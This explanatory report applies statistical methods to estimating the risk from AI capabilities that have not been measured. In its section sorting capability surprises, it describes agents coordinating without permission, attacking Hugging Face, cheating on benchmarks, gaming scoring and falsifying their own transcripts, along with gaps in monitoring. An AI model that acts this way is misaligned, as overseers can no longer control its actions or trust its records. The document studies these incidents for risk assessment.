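Peter Walley proposed a more cautious method in 1996, using the example of drawing marbles from a bag when nobody knows what colours it contains. His "imprecise Dirichlet model" adds $s$ imaginary observations to the $N$ real ones and doesn't say which categories they belong to. If none of them belong to the category of interest, which has $n_c$ real observations, its probability is $n_c/(N+s)$. If all of them do, it is $(n_c+s)/(N+s)$. For a category nobody has seen, $n_c$ is zero, so the bounds are

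$$0 \le P(\text{next incident is new}) \le \frac{s}{N+s}.$$

Walley suggested setting $s$ to 1 or 2. With 40 incidents, these values give upper bounds of 2.4% and 4.8%, far below the Good–Turing estimate of 15%.

The bounds are so low because they don't depend on how varied the log is. *Learning from multinomial data* (Coolen and Augustin, 2005) lists this among several criticisms of the model, some of which Walley shared. Its alternative represents each category as a single segment of a wheel, with the segment sizes unknown. Each of $N$ observations is a line on the wheel, and the lines cut it into $N$ slices, each equally likely to contain the next observation. A slice between two lines of the same type must belong to that type, but a slice between lines of different types could contain a new one. If $k$ types have been observed, there are $k$ slices of the second kind, so the probability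 that the next observation is a new type is between 0 and $k/N$.

| Method | 40 incidents of 13 types, 6 seen once | 40 incidents of one type | 40 incidents of 40 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| Walley, $s$ = 2 | 0 to 4.8% | 0 to 4.8% | 0 to 4.8% |
| Coolen and Augustin | 0 to 32.5% | 0 to 2.5% | 0 to 100% |

Walley's answer in the last column is hard to accept, because someone who has seen 40 different kinds of incident in 40 tries should not put the chance of another new kind below 5%. Coolen and Augustin's range is more believable, but it is very wide, and its lower end of 0 is almost as hard to accept in that column. They concede that their method may be too cautious.

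Coolen (2011), in *Nonparametric predictive inference in reliability and risk*, imagines a manufacturer with 200 warranty failures on record. If they came from 5 failure modes, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is at most 5/200, or 2.5%. If they came from 25 modes, it is at most 12.5%. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers have also named two other modes that haven't yet occurred. The chance that the next failure comes from either of them is at most 2/200, or 1%, in both cases, because having seen more kinds of failure is no reason to suspect those two in particular. The bound is therefore tighter for a danger that somebody has named, such as an AI that excels at ransom negotiation, than for dangers nobody has described.

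### From a new incident to a catastrophe

The 15% in the invented log is the chance that the next incident is of a new type. It is not a yearly probability, and it does not measure harm. To estimate the unlisted remainder from it, an analyst also needs the number of incidents a year and the share of new types that are catastrophic.

If the 40 incidents occurred over two years, there were 20 a year, and at 15%, about 3 a year would be of a new type. If 1 in 100 of those were a catastrophe, the remainder would be about 3% a year, and the total in the regulator's example would rise from 2% to 4.9%. If 1 in 1,000 were, the total would be 2.3% and the system would pass. The highest rate at which it would still pass is about 1 catastrophe in 290 new-type incidents.

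The log doesn't show which of these is right. None of its 13 types was a catastrophe, but that would happen about 88% of the time if 1 in 100 types were catastrophic, and about 99% of the time if 1 in 1,000 were. So the method replaces a guess about the total risk with a guess about how bad an unknown type of incident is likely to be. That may be an easier guess, since people can look at how severe earlier new types were, but severity is what the regulator most needs to know. New types could also be worse than old ones if developers have already dealt with the easy, common problems.

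### What the estimate assumes

Good–Turing assumes that incidents are independent draws from a process that stays the same, that people sort them into types consistently, and that the log is complete or at least a fair sample. None of these assumptions fully holds for AI incidents.

The estimate depends on how the analysts choose the categories. If they merged the six one-off types into three broader pairs, no type would have occurred only once and the estimate would be 0%. If they instead listed each of the 18 cases of cheating separately, because each used a different trick, 24 types would have occurred once and the estimate would be 60%. The same 40 incidents can therefore give estimates from 0 to 60%. Reliability engineers know this problem. *Unobserved, re-defined, unknown or removed failure modes in competing risks*, by Coolen-Maturi and Coolen, studies how redefining failure modes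 changes the inference. Fixing the categories in advance would at least stop a developer from choosing them to get the estimate it wants.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in a single attack. If that attack is one of the six one-offs in the log, counting it as 700 incidents would leave five one-offs among 739 incidents and lower the estimate from 15% to 0.7%. Counting it once is clearly better because the agents were influencing one another, but many cases will be less obvious.

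Reporting is patchy. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all major AI companies and wants the companies to log them systematically. Gaps in the log can bias the estimate in either direction. The log will have too few one-off incidents if staff fail to recognise strange ones, and too many if companies publish only novel incidents and leave out repeated cases of ordinary cheating.

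Good rules could fix most of that, but the assumption that the process stays the same is much harder to satisfy. Corbet could expect the same butterflies in his third year of trapping, but AI developers release more capable models every few months, with new tools and new users. An estimate from last year's incidents describes how often last year's models would have produced something new. The capabilities that matter most to a regulator are the ones that are new in the next model, and these could not have appeared in the log.

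### Sorting the surprises

Only a few AI capability surprises have been published, but they are worth sorting by whether people had thought of the capability but not tested for it, tested for it but underestimated it, or not thought of it at all.

The most serious case so far is the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 real software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had discovered a way to exchange messages. In less than a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the benchmark was scored. The counts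 are approximate because the investigators had only six days at OpenAI, lacked a small part of the data, and had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable to read transcripts.

OpenAI tested the agents' hacking skill, which ExploitGym measures, but not their ability to organise themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. A benchmark that scores agents one at a time can't measure this kind of cooperation.

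No earlier test appears to have tracked unauthorised coordination. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the day after the agents' main message board appeared, rates the company's new models in cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. These categories don't include coordination. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym runs, and it plans more evaluations of how agents interact.

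There were warnings, however. An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant it was. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run behind the main model involved, it found that agents had been communicating without permission there too. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during training, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply, so an indicator that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed the change.

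This case is best classed as untested. OpenAI called the coordination unexpected, but it had trained its models to work together through an official tool, so someone could have foreseen that they might also do so outside that tool and commissioned a test.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is nearly the opposite case. Its hacking skill alarmed Anthropic enough that the company initially gave the model only to selected organisations, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been tracking that kind of skill since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and put the model about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval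 of 3 to 13 months. The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Someone extending the trend would have predicted the improvement but expected it later, so the surprise came from underestimating the pace of a capability that was already being measured.

Even here, the choice of indicator mattered a lot. The model scored close to the maximum on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI's models rely on, and on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Newer benchmarks, including ExploitGym, showed the gap between the two models.

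Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them, that models hadn't already saturated, so it looked at real discoveries. Across 21 notable organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws, and earlier models were already good at finding them. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw. Without a benchmark that could still measure improvement, nobody can say for sure whether the model's ability to find flaws was a surprise.

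Cheating was also underestimated. In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that later ran on ExploitGym, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR's estimate of how long a software task the model could complete depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating. The same behaviour can therefore raise the risk and make an indicator less reliable. OpenAI's review found that elaborate cheating had also been increasing during training. The general problem was already known, since OpenAI had studied it for a decade, but few people would have predicted what it led to in July.

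Some agents in the July attack also tampered with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Safety researchers had long worried about this kind of concealment, so it belongs with the untested cases, though that classification is less certain than it is for the coordination.

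| Surprise | What tests had covered | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview exploiting flaws | About fifteen benchmarks, several nearly exhausted | Underestimated |
| Mythos Preview finding flaws | No benchmark with room at the top | Untested, size unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on tasks | METR's task suite | Underestimated |
| Coordination among OpenAI's agents | Agents' individual hacking skill | Untested |
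| Agents falsifying their transcripts | Apparently nothing specific | Probably untested |

The table leaves out the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, because testers already knew the models could hack. Those incidents were failures to isolate the tests.

### What the record can't tell us

The table contains no unconceived cases, but this is weak evidence that truly unimagined capabilities are rare. Even if 30% of surprises were unconceived, five independent cases would include none 17% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because these five aren't independent, since two come from one model and two from one attack.

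The classification also depends on how specific an earlier description must be to count as a prediction. The worry that AI agents may work together against instructions is old, but a tester was unlikely to have listed the possibility that agents on separate tasks would find each other through a shared software service, assign one another jobs and give up their own scores for the group. Depending on how strict the standard is, every surprise or none could count as predicted. The fairest rule is to count a surprise as predicted only if someone had already written a description specific enough to build a test from. Applying this rule properly would take dated lists of the dangers that developers considered, which would be well worth publishing.

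Good–Turing is no help with a record this small. Each of the five surprises is its own type, so the estimated chance that the next one will be a new type is 100%, and Coolen and Augustin's range is 0 to 100%. The table also doesn't provide a margin ratio like the one NASA's researchers drew from rockets and reactors, because a list of surprises leaves out every time the tests were right. Three of the cases were untested and two were underestimated, but this doesn't mean that untested capabilities carry more of the risk.

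The table supports a narrower conclusion, that more and harder tests would have caught many of these surprises. Most of them involved capabilities that somebody could have tested, or had tested with a benchmark that was too easy.

### Counting capabilities with an automated search

Researchers could get far more data by searching for capabilities instead of waiting for incidents. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites a framework from software testing, "Software Testing as Species Discovery", which treats each test input as a trapped animal and each new behaviour of the program as a new species. The tester can then estimate how likely the next input is to reveal a new behaviour.

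Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, built a search of this kind for AI. One model acts as a scientist and keeps proposing open-ended tasks, which another model or a copy of the same one attempts. They report that the search revealed thousands of capabilities in models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, including surprising abilities and failures. People who checked the automatic scoring mostly agreed with it.

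A search like this would avoid several weaknesses of an incident log. The model stays frozen, so the process is stable. The researchers record every attempt and can apply one set of categories throughout. They could run the roughly 6,200 tasks needed to bring the worst-case error down to one percentage point. They could also check the method by using the first half of a search to predict how many new types the second half will find.

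The sampling would have to change, though, because Good–Turing needs tasks drawn at random, with repeats allowed. If the scientist model avoids repeating itself, which is sensible when the goal is discovery, almost every type will occur only once and the estimated unseen share will be near 100%.

*Automated Capability Discovery* reports discoveries but does not estimate how many remain. The closest attempt at such an estimate is *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), which estimates how many theorems language models know, using the same statistics as the butterfly problem. The method suits theorems well because it is fairly clear when two answers name the same one. Dangerous capabilities have no such natural unit, and anyone who counted them would still have to judge how harmful the unseen ones are.

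A more basic limit is that the estimate covers only what this particular search might find next. If it gives a 1% chance that the next task will reveal a new type of capability, that figure applies only to tasks the scientist model would propose, and attackers will try different ones. Tasks the scientist model would never propose contribute nothing to the estimate. A search that sets tasks for one agent at a time would also have missed the coordination in July.

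Researchers could sample real requests from users instead, which would fix the mismatch with actual use. But common requests would then dominate the estimate. If only 1 in 10 million conversations involved an unseen type of capability, a system with a billion conversations a month would still have about 100 such conversations monthly.

Comparing two different searches can give a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose one scientist model finds 200 types of dangerous capability and another finds 150, with 100 in common. The second found half of what the first found, so it probably finds about half of all types, which puts the total at around 300. Together they have found 250, leaving about 50. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing some and then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The method assumes that the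 two searches are independent, but two language models trained on much of the same text are not. They tend to find and miss the same things, so the true number left is probably more than 50.

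## Do measured skills predict unmeasured ones?

Evaluators can try to count unseen capabilities with incident logs and automated searches, but it may be easier to predict them from the capabilities already measured. If one general ability drives most of what an AI system can do, a regulator who knows the system's general level can infer roughly how well it would negotiate a ransom, even without a negotiation benchmark. The estimated risk from unmeasured capabilities could then rise with general ability, and finding no dangerous capabilities on existing tests would be more reassuring about untested ones. But if skills are uneven, a system's general level is a poor guide to any particular unmeasured skill.

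### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is one measure of a model's general capability. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, so it can be used to compare models even when any single benchmark would have gone from very hard to nearly solved between their releases.

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles a technique that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, which is its index. Each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

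$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% on average when its capability index equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. As a model's capability index goes from 140 to 150, its expected score on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, rises from 39% to 59%. Its expected score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles with a steeper slope, rises from 25% to 72%.

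Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the scores. It then rescales the results to put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval. That interval measures uncertainty about the model's position on the scale, not how well the model would do at something unfamiliar.

Predicting a model's score on a benchmark requires the model's index and the benchmark's difficulty, $D_b$, and slope, $\alpha_b$. Evaluators can learn the difficulty and slope only by running some models on the benchmark. The index can therefore help estimate the newest system's score on a test that exists but that nobody has run on that system. If a capability has no test, $D_b$ and $\alpha_b$ are unknown, and the formula allows any score from near 0 to near 100%.

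Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low on the index even if they are very capable in their own field. A regulator who relied on the index alone could approve a model built for one dangerous task.

### How much a single factor explains

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for a common factor. This method finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first sum captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it is close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second was borderline when compared with random data, and the rest looked like noise. Epoch AI filled in missing scores using scores from the most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

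Benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

These correlations are high, but they still leave large prediction errors. If two scores have an ordinary correlation of $r$, knowing one reduces the typical error in predicting the other to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of its original size. That is 61% for a correlation of 0.79 and 73% for 0.68. A regulator who predicted an unmeasured skill from one test in a different category would still have nearly three quarters of the original uncertainty.

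Differences in release date inflate the correlations. As Epoch AI points out, when two models are released years apart, the newer one will score higher on almost any benchmark. Suppose general progress over time explains 70% of the variation in each of two skills, and the rest is unrelated. The correlation across all models is then 0.7, but the two skills are uncorrelated among models released on the same day. So the index is decent evidence that next year's systems will be better at most things, including untested ones, but much weaker evidence about which of this month's systems is the best negotiator.

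Noise has the opposite effect, making related skills look less related. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard whose overall scores contain substantial measurement noise. If random error accounted for 20% of the variation in each of two benchmarks (an invented figure), an observed correlation of 0.73 would imply a true one of about 0.91. Nobody can tell from the 0.73 alone whether noise or release dates distort it more.

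Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilić found one. Those studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested were much weaker than today's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same kind of analysis to 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Krakauer stresses that in psychology, "general intelligence" refers to correlations between abilities, not just the number of abilities someone has. A system that passes forty tests may have one general ability or forty separate ones.

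### Why skills might move together

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because developers work on all of them. AlphaGo fits the contingent world because it was superhuman at playing Go but could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep one because training to predict ordinary web text also made them good at many language tasks that had previously needed specialised systems.

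The two worlds produce nearly the same benchmark scores but have very different implications for unmeasured skills. In a deep world, a higher index means more of every capability, including those nobody has thought of. In a contingent world, unmeasured skills depend on what developers have trained. A skill that no one trains will probably lag behind the index, which is reassuring. But a developer might train a skill, such as bargaining for a sales assistant, without testing for its dangerous uses, and that skill could be well ahead of the index.

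Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which it calls "Claudiness" because Claude models score highest on it. Models with high scores tend to be good at agentic tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics, which matches Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy investment in specialised training data to be stronger evidence, though such training might also improve other skills. It suggests testing whether a benchmark of something unusual correlates with the general factor. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what was in a model's training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for that model.

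The workshop on AI risk modelling took a view closer to the deep view, at least for skills within a single attack. Jackson and colleagues say that capabilities "tend to move in tandem", so a model that is useful for creating malware is probably also useful for avoiding detection. They offer this as a plausible example, not a measured result. In the earlier example of a two-stage attack, correlated estimates raised the expected chance of success only from 9% to about 11%, but the effect is larger with more stages. Suppose an attack has five stages, and half of AI systems succeed at each stage 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The average success rate per stage is 50%, so an analyst who treated the stages as unrelated would estimate the chance of completing the whole attack as 0.5⁵, or 3%. The true average is about 16%, because nearly all the successes come from the systems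 that are good at every stage.

Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models treat the stages as unrelated. Correcting this takes a lot of work because the number of pairwise correlations grows quickly, from 10 for five parameters to 45 for ten.

### Evidence that skills are uneven

AI systems often succeed at hard tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "jagged" and recommends that evaluators report a profile of strengths and weaknesses. For example, most people do almost perfectly on the ARC-AGI puzzles and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the reverse. This is a problem for expert elicitation, because a specialist who infers an AI's other skills from its puzzle-solving may be relying on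 a pattern that holds only for humans.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines this unevenness inside the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that between August and mid-October its agents succeeded without human help 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

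This gap doesn't refute a common factor, because one kind of task may simply be harder. In the index's formula, the same system would have these two success rates if the coding work were about 12 points more difficult, assuming a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's, or about 30 points more difficult, assuming WeirdML's. Evidence against a common factor would have to come from several models and show that those better at monitoring were no better at coding. But for a regulator, unknown difficulty is nearly as bad as a missing factor, because someone who knew only the 79% success rate would have had no way to guess the 25% one.

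The tasks that go into an index are also unusual because a computer can usually check the answers, so developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to work that is harder to check. If so, the link between the index and other skills is changing, and a relationship estimated from older models will give misleading predictions. Hacking skill could improve faster than a general index because it is easy to check whether an exploit works, while negotiation and scientific judgement could improve more slowly.

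METR's latest results are consistent with this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the skills relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement than on coding. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Measurement is difficult partly because it takes so much specialist time. Having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of work before any model is tested.

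Extrapolating from the index to real work can produce large errors. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from the index of how long a task models can complete with what OpenAI and Google see in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the projected length is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of this gap probably reflects differences in how people choose and time the tasks, rather than prediction error. But even if those differences explained a factor of ten, the projection would still be too high by a factor of three or four.

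### Abilities that appear suddenly

A general index would be least useful for predicting skills that appear abruptly. Some researchers report "emergent" abilities, which are almost absent in smaller models and then show up in larger ones. Sceptics reply that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that partial credit would have shown steady progress.

Simple arithmetic supports the sceptics' explanation. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get every one right.

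| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

The success rate per step improves gradually, while the chance of finishing the whole task goes from negligible to high. Steep benchmarks show a milder version of this. A gain of about 13 index points takes a model from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, which is less than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

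A sudden jump in ability can be dangerous even if it appears only under all-or-nothing scoring. A ransomware attack, for example, does its damage only if the whole attack works, so the success rate for the whole attack is the one that matters for risk. The sceptics' point is more useful as advice to testers, who can see a jump coming if they score each step separately. That doesn't help with a skill nobody tests, and some skills might still jump even under the finest scoring.

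### Laboratory work as a test case

Laboratory work is a good test of whether measured skills predict unmeasured ones, because much of it depends on tacit knowledge. An AI can take a written exam on laboratory methods, but a beginner who uses it has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe the problem, and carry out the advice by hand. Suppose the AI answers 90% of written questions correctly, and the beginner asks the right question 60% of the time and follows a correct answer properly half the time. The AI's help then works in 27% of cases, and a perfect exam score would raise that only to 30%.

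The natural way to measure this is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign beginners to work with an AI or with ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each group complete a set of harmless tasks. If specialists predict the result beforehand from the AI's scores on written tests, the trial also shows how far off such predictions tend to be. The predictions could be too low as well as too high, since an AI might help in ways that no exam covers, such as by encouraging a discouraged beginner to continue.

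Such trials have to be fairly large. If 20% of beginners succeed without AI and 30% with it, researchers need about 290 people in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 75 in each group, the chance is only about 30%, so "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the AI didn't help. A trial also tests only one generation of AI, and inexperience may matter less if later systems can watch through a camera and spot mistakes.

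### Using an index to estimate the remainder

An analyst could use a regression to turn a general index into a prediction about a missing skill. Suppose testers have a ransom negotiation test and have run it on 12 older systems, with index values of 129, 131 and so on up to 151. The best straight line gives a score of 30% at an index of 140, plus 1.5 percentage points for each further index point. The actual scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation $s$ of 8 points. (All these figures are invented.)

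The regulator's new system has an index of 160, so its predicted score is 60%. The 90% prediction interval is

$$60 \pm 1.81 \times s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{S}},$$

where $n$ is 12, $x_0$ is the new system's index, $\bar{x}$ is the older systems' average of 140, and $S$ is 572, the sum of their squared distances from that average. The square root is 1.34, and the interval runs from 41% to 79%. For a system with an index of 140, the interval would be plus or minus 15 points instead of 19. The last term under the root causes the difference, because errors in the slope matter more the further one extrapolates.

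Without a negotiation test, the analyst has no line for negotiation. The analyst can use one from other dangerous skills, but has to allow for negotiation being easier or harder than those skills. If scores on different skills typically differ by 15 points at the same index, the standard deviation of the prediction rises from 10.7 to $\sqrt{10.7^2+15^2}$, or 18.4. For a skill unlike anything tested, the difference might be 25 points.

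To convert a score into a risk, suppose the skill becomes dangerous when a system scores above 80%, and that such a system has a 10% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The table adds the resulting remainder to the listed risk of 2%.

| Missing skill | 90% interval for the score | Chance that the score is above 80% | Remainder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older systems tested on it | 41–79% | 4.5% | 0.45% | 2.4% |
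| No test, but similar to tested skills | 27–93% | 15% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| No test, and unlike tested skills | 11–100% | 24% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

The predicted score is 60% in every row, but the system meets the 3% limit only in the first, because a wider interval puts more probability above the danger level. If the prediction had been 90%, a wider interval would have lowered the estimated risk, so more uncertainty doesn't always count against the developer.

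The remainder now depends on how capable the system is. With an index of 150 instead of 160, the middle row's remainder would be about 0.4% and the system would pass. This is an improvement over a fixed leak or a margin ratio, neither of which depends on capability.

Researchers could estimate the 15 points by hiding one benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the others. Hiding a whole category, such as every coding test, would better estimate the error for unfamiliar skills. That estimate would probably still be too low, because nearly all the remaining benchmarks consist of tasks that one model does alone and a computer can mark. The coordination among OpenAI's agents in July involved more than one agent, and a computer could not have marked it.

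The table also covers only one missing skill. If five skills like the one in the first row were missing, and their chances of being dangerous were independent, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 21%. At the same 10% yearly risk, the remainder would be about 2.1% and the system would fail. A common factor would reduce that figure, since the dangerous skills would tend to occur together in the same systems, but the analyst would still have to decide how many missing skills to count.
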